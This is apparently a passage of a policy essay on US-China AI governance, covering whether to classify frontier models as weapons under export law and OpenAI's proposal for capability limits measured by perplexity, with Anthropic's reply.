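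Qing Yuan wants governments to stop treating AI as a tool or a weapon in their rivalry and to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. The phrase probably refers to strategy rather than legal categories, but the complaint would also apply to a Munitions List entry for frontier models. Starting there would also suit Beijing, because joint flood warnings would build some trust without opening Chinese models to inspection.

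China's domestic law may become a better basis for talks. China does not yet have a single national AI law. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that on November 3 an official of the country's planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive one, with safety standards covering the whole life of a system. If those standards include tests for loss of control, American officials could compare them with their own, but the promise of faster work does not show what the standards will contain.

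The best argument for the weapon label is that rivals have made serious agreements about weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles even though each believed the other wanted to destroy it. Beijing also fears American models already. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's infrastructure, so calling them weapons is unlikely to shock him.

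The legal consequences of labelling AI a weapon would hinder the cooperation that looks most achievable, which is sharing test methods and warnings. Since 1990 US law has suspended arms export licences for China unless the president makes an exception. If a frontier model were on the Munitions List, an American expert who explained its dangerous failures to Chinese officials could be exporting technical data to a banned destination. The president could allow it, but each exchange would need a political decision, and the incident channel is supposed to work within hours.

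Classifying AI as a weapon makes more sense for systems that armies use. Arms law already covers these systems, the EU's AI Act excludes them, and the Shenzhen understanding concerns them. Keeping commercial models under other rules would let the US and China discuss weapons in one forum and model safety in another. They would still compete over chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the latest US chip restrictions to test the truce.

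Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis. If that crisis were a cyberattack by an AI model, politicians would face great pressure to call models weapons just when their experts most needed to share information with each other. Officials would be wise to decide in advance what those experts may share.

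### The proposal for a limit on capability

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for such limits while accepting that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises two principles, that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

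OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each actual next token, or piece of text. For a passage of *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. At one in four, its perplexity would be 4, so a lower number means a better model. To compare scores, developers would have to test their models on the same passages and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

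Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. A developer could therefore comply with a limit on loss while using reinforcement learning to make its models more capable, much as the Soviet missile complied with the wording of the Outer Space Treaty.

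One advantage of basing an agreement on perplexity is that inspections would reveal far less than METR's assessment did, so rivals might accept them. An inspector could bring a sealed set of unpublished texts, watch the company run its model on them, and leave with a single number. But the inspector would have to be sure that the company had not kept a better model elsewhere, which is the problem inspectors had in Iraq.

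OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first suggested the idea, wanted the limits to use other measurements alongside loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers candidates such as how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. A limit that combined a perplexity score with such evidence would be harder to game, but also harder for a foreign government to check.

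OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. American developers that agreed to a shared limit might also need the antitrust exemption that AI companies have already requested. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can make promises for Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Their absence would matter little at first, because a limit set near the American frontier would not affect weaker models. But open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by less than a year, so American developers would have about that long to bring Chinese developers into the agreement.
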